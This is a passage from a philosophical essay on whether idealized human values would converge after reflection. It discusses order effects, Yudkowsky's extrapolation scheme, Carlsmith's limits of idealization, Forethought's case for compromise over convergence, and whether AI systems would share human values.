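Suppose Alice will read a soldier's memoir and a pacifist's essays. If she starts with the memoir, she comes to admire courage and finds the essays naive. If she starts with the essays, the memoir disgusts her. She ends up with the same information in both cases but different values.

This could not happen to a Bayesian who was only learning facts, because her final odds would depend on the total evidence, not the order in which it arrived. So if the order of reflection affects people's final values, they are not just updating a fixed prior on evidence, and the agreement theorem does not describe what they are doing. We could call the effect of order a mistake and remove it from the idealization. But both Alices know all the facts, so somebody would need other grounds for deciding which one had made the mistake.

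The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose essay on the limits of idealized values Forethought cites, thinks that full information does not determine how a person, say Alice, should settle conflicts between her own desires, or how much weight she should give a firm intuition that clashes with a simple principle. We might let Alice's present opinions determine how she reflects, but she may be undecided about that too, or prefer a method that protects her from unwelcome facts. Relying on her idealized opinions would be circular, because we would first need to know how to idealize her. Her approval of the process afterwards would not be enough either, because successful brainwashing would also produce approval.

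Yudkowsky tries to avoid the circle by starting with people as they are. The system would first work out what Alice would count as wisdom if she knew more and thought faster. It would then let that wiser Alice choose the next definition, and so on. He accepts that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different stable results, and would be content with any that produced a good place to live. That may be sensible for a designer, but it means giving up the claim that there is a single thing humanity would want.

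Each step also takes Alice further from her present self. If she knew everything, she might care most about something she cannot now understand, and it would be hard to say whether she had become wise or merely changed. Yudkowsky imagines that our distant future selves have an 80% chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot grasp. He thinks this might not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but would probably justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

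This caution fits the kind of convergence that seems most likely, which is agreement on what to reject. Carlsmith points out that a person's possible idealized selves could differ greatly and still reject many of the same things. If none of Alice's idealized selves would torture cats, she has a good reason not to, even if they never agree on what to do instead. Where they differ, he thinks she has to choose which of them to trust.

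### Convergence or compromise

One reason to expect convergence is that people already agree on a lot, and many apparent disputes about values are really about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Better evidence could then end the dispute, as it ended the everyday disagreements in *Aumann-agreement is common*. Yudkowsky expects clearer thinking to help too. He also thinks kind wishes have an advantage over hostile ones, because the wishes of two groups that hate each other cancel out, while the wishes of people who care about everyone add up.

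Moral views on slavery, democracy and the treatment of women have also moved closer together over the past few centuries, but Forethought doubts that this shows what reflection alone would do. People may have converged because industrial societies reward certain values, or because trade and the threat of force reward conformity. For example, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under intense pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Campaigning by those who were mistreated also helped drive past reforms, and it may be missing in future, because chickens cannot campaign and developers could design digital minds that never complained.

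People may also agree now partly because they can do so little. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only the satisfaction of preferences both want to cure diseases. With much more advanced technology, the first might want to create minds in undifferentiated bliss, while the second might see little value in minds with hardly any preferences. Forethought compares reflection to walking. Two people who start in the same place are still close together after ten metres, but they may be far apart after a hundred miles. The comparison illustrates divergence but is not evidence for it, because a longer walk would bring the two people together if good arguments drew them towards the same place.

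Forethought thinks it unlikely that most people would converge on the correct moral view and be motivated to act on it. Even two people who wanted to maximise pleasure could disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of mind can have them most efficiently. Forethought sees no reason to expect them to agree if there are no moral facts to guide them.

This standard is demanding because the essay assumes that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. A much vaguer agreement could be enough to prevent a disaster. Yudkowsky suspects that people would want his system to provide only "emergency first aid" and leave the rest of the future to them. Forethought's argument counts strongly against using extrapolated wishes to design an ideal world, but much less against using them to rule out a few terrible ones.

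Forethought puts more hope in compromise. Suppose most people want a pleasant, familiar kind of society, and a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible. The majority could have our galaxy and the minority could have all the others that humanity can reach. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted without changing their values. People who care about bliss and people who care about wisdom might also agree to create a society with plenty of both.

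A small disagreement can be harder to settle in this way than a large one. If two groups both want to devote all available resources to worship, but to different gods, neither has much to offer the other. Either could strike a better bargain with a group that cared mainly about nature. Compromise is also vulnerable to threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she could threaten to mistreat them unless he gives her what she wants. Bob then loses whether or not he gives in, and could end up worse off than if he had never dealt with her. A majority could also ban something it did not care about but a minority valued highly.

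Both approaches raise the question of whether AI systems would converge with people. Forethought thinks that if humans did agree closely after reflection, the cause would probably be something that could also persuade other minds, such as unusually strong arguments, because shared human preferences are too vague to settle the details. That is plausible for detailed agreement about the best future. But shared human nature may be enough to produce more basic agreement, such as wanting to avoid pain, and an AI system might not share that nature.
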